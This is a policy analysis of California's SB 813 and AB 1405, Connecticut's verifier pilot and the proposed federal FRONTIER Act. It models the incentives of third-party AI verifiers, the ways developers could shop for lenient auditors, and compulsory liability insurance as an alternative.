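On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state Senate gave SB 813 final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although LawAI's essay describes the bill as having failed.

Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme that starts in October 2027. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill had not advanced by September, according to MLex (2026), and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before a House committee.

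| | California | Connecticut | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from up to five | The developer, from those with a federal licence |
| Who pays | The developer may | Not specified | Probably the developer |
| Independence rules | No fee that depends on the result, no auditing of one's own work | Each IVO proposes its own conflict-of-interest policy | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations |
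| What the developer gains | Evidence it can use in court | Evidence it can use in some private lawsuits | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Who checks the verifier | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | Department of Commerce |
| What the public sees | Designation criteria and details of registered auditors | Participation must be "transparent to the public" | A summary and a redacted report |

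### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified AI product. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Legislators eventually dropped the presumption too.

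By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither the shield nor the commission. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of being sued over serious harm and, if sued, a 50% chance of losing $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so a certificate that grants immunity is worth that much to the developer even if it does nothing for safety. If an audit only serves as evidence and lowers the chance of losing the case from 50% to 45%, it is worth $1 million a year.

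A more dangerous developer would gain more from immunity. With a 20% chance of a lawsuit, it would save $50 million a year, so it would have the strongest reason to find a lenient verifier. Untrustworthy websites seem to have sought the TRUSTe seal for a similar reason. Legal benefits can also make a certificate matter more than the information in it, as happened with bond ratings when banks needed highly rated bonds.

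The shield gave developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and the small advantage in court may not persuade many to pay for one. Purchasers would probably have to ask developers for verification.

The court provision depends on whether an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. A developer could therefore cite an audit that found serious faults, though the injured person's lawyer would surely raise those faults.

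The legislature also narrowed the definition of an audit. In an earlier draft, an audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which sounds more like a SOC 2 examination than a test of the model. IVOs must still show that they can assess a model's risks.

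### California's rules for auditors

Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must report each year on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them.

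AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main independence rules:

- An auditor can't have a financial or personal interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count.
- It can't audit a control that it designed or operated for the developer.
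- It can't assign someone who had a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work improves on arrangements like AIUC's, but the limit on auditors taking jobs with the developer is weaker than in an earlier draft. The draft made them wait 12 months after the audit, while the final law lets them start negotiating the day after they finish.

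Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, including the AICPA standards that already apply to SOC 2 reports.

The auditor must give the developer a report describing the deficiencies it found and any gaps in its evidence, but AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish the report. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and can remove it from the register. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient audit, so complaints would have to come from purchasers who had seen the report or from the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

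OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws. BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was creating a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more audits being required or expected.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits. Each developer must hire an auditor of its choice every year and publish a summary of the findings.

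### Connecticut's five verifiers

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for its pilot, which runs until March 2031. The pilot replaces a similar one in an earlier bill, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent and proposes an acceptable level, a measurement method and a target for each risk. The department therefore approves outcomes that the verifiers wrote, whereas in Hadfield's model the government sets the outcomes.

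This could let developers shop for a lenient standard. Suppose one IVO accepts a chatbot that leaks records in up to 1 of every 1,000 test attacks, and another accepts up to 1 in 100. If the department approves both, a developer whose chatbot leaks in 1 of 200 attacks will go to the second IVO and pass, without anyone breaking a rule.

A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for a harm the verification covered. It cannot use the evidence in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition encourages developers to repair faults, but it also makes an IVO that requires few corrections more attractive to them.

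The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. If approving the IVOs takes six months, the evaluators will have nine months of results. They could compare how often verified and unverified products fail the same tests, but they will probably see too few serious accidents to learn anything from them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes much further, but only for the largest developers. A developer would need an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Other large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

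The IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident involving the model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The process would work like this:

1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it the records, staff interviews and access to systems that it reasonably needs.
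2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The IVO would also have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

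These powers are much stronger than METR's were when it investigated OpenAI's agents, because a developer that withheld information from its IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time would also make it harder for the developer to soften the findings before officials saw them, though the IVO could still discuss them with the developer beforehand.

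Purchasers would learn far more than they can from today's trust portals. But developers could redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might be what purchasers most wanted to read. The government could review redactions that seemed too broad.

The standard leaves verifiers plenty of room to disagree. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and a disaster would cost $5 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% expects $5 billion of harm a year and passes the model, while one who puts it at 2% expects $100 billion and fails it. Competent verifiers could easily differ by this much, so a developer could look for one who estimates the risk as low.

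King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends this flexibility because the bill keeps detailed technical standards out of law. He is right that fixed tests would soon become outdated. But the more judgment a verifier has to use, the more it matters who chose it.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's mandatory audits would probably conflict with it. California's IVO scheme might survive because it is voluntary.

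### One developer and three verifiers

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which could reward leniency. The texts support this objection, since none of them assigns verifiers to developers or limits how many years a developer can keep the same one.

Suppose a developer must be assessed every year, and verifiers A, B and C are all licensed to do it. Each assessment earns the verifier $2 million in profit. A has this year's contract and finds a serious fault. If A reports the fault, the developer will avoid A whenever it can. A also expects $18 million in profit from other clients over the following six years. If A hid the fault and the government found out and removed its licence, A would lose all its future profit.

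| How the developer gets its verifier | A's later profit from this developer if it reports the fault | If it hides the fault | Chance of losing its licence needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | $0 | $12 million | 40% |
| A different verifier each year, which the developer picks | $0 | $6 million | 25% |
| Fixed rotation: A, B, C | $4 million | $4 million | Any |
| Random assignment each year | $4 million on average | $4 million on average | Any |

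Under free choice, hiding the fault would leave A with $30 million of future profit instead of $18 million. If hiding it carried a 40% chance of losing its licence, A would expect to keep 60% of the $30 million, or $18 million, so it would gain nothing by hiding the fault.

If a rule requires only that developers change verifiers, a developer can alternate between two lenient ones, A and B, and never hire C, who is strict. The rule then only halves what A gains by pleasing the client. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors was a rule of this kind, and it didn't prevent false reports.

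Under fixed rotation, a verifier has no reason to compete for the same developer's future assessments. But the order is known in advance, so if the next verifier is known to be lenient, the developer can delay a risky release until that verifier's year. Under random assignment, the developer can't plan around the verifier until one is drawn.

Neither method helps if A hopes to sell the developer something else. If a good relationship would bring A $1 million a year in consulting profit, pleasing the developer would be worth $6 million over six years, even under random assignment. The law would also have to ban such sales.

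Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But if developers still chose their verifiers, verifier A would receive the $12 million from the pool instead.

### Whether verifiers would fear losing their licences

Fathom defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that it sets one public standard and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The threat of revocation could deter poor work, but that depends on how likely the government is to notice it.

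The bill's revocation rules usefully give IVOs a strong reason to put bad news in writing. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. However, IVOs could also protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

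The government could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If a different IVO did the work, this would be a back-check like those in Gujarat. But the bill permits these checks and does not require them. If the government repeated one assessment in ten and always caught a hidden fault, A would face a 10% chance of losing its licence, far below the 40% needed under free choice.

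The same checks would be much more effective if verifiers were assigned to developers at random. A verifier with no reason to please the developer might still skip tests to save money. But if skipping them saved the verifier $1 million and risked $22 million in future profit, about a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

However, officials may hesitate to use the power. If only two IVOs had licences, closing one could leave several of the largest developers without a verifier. The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

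Lawsuits would add little pressure. The FRONTIER Act would protect an IVO from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. This protection is sensible because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar lawsuit. But it means a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

The threat is weaker in the states. California must write procedures for removing IVOs, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's work. Connecticut can revoke approval after a verified model causes harm that exposes a flaw in the verification. Approval also loses value as the pilot nears its end, so an IVO would have little to lose in early 2031 unless the state had extended the pilot.

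Verifiers would also want to protect their reputations, and the FRONTIER Act would strengthen that incentive by making their reports public. Purchasers could compare several reports by the same IVO and notice if it never recommended an expensive repair. In California, purchasers may never see the reports. A reputation for leniency could even help an IVO, since developers choose which one to hire.

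### Compulsory insurance instead

LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. A developer would pay the premium and could presumably still choose its insurer, but a wrong assessment would cost the insurer much more than it costs a verifier.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in insured harm, so expected claims are $20 million a year. An IVO that wrongly approves the developer keeps its $3 million fee, but an insurer that makes the same mistake and charges a $5 million premium loses an average of $15 million a year. A developer shopping for a policy that cheap would have to find an insurer willing to accept that expected loss.

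A careless insurer that charges a low premium has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and in the meantime it will win business from careful insurers. If it has only $500 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, which the low premium covers. The victims would bear the rest of the loss.

The government would therefore have to make sure that insurers could pay. American states have far more experience supervising insurers' finances than supervising AI verifiers, although they rely heavily on credit ratings when they supervise insurers.

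Compulsory insurance would also conflict with legal immunity. An insurer pays when its customer is liable, so if a certificate made the developer immune, as in the first version of SB 813, the insurer would have nothing to pay and no reason to care whether the certificate was accurate. The final version of the bill leaves liability largely in place.

A law could combine licensing and insurance by letting the insurer choose the IVO. The IVO would then want to please a client that loses money when the IVO misses a fault. As with AIUC's policies, though, this would work best for harm within the policy's limit.
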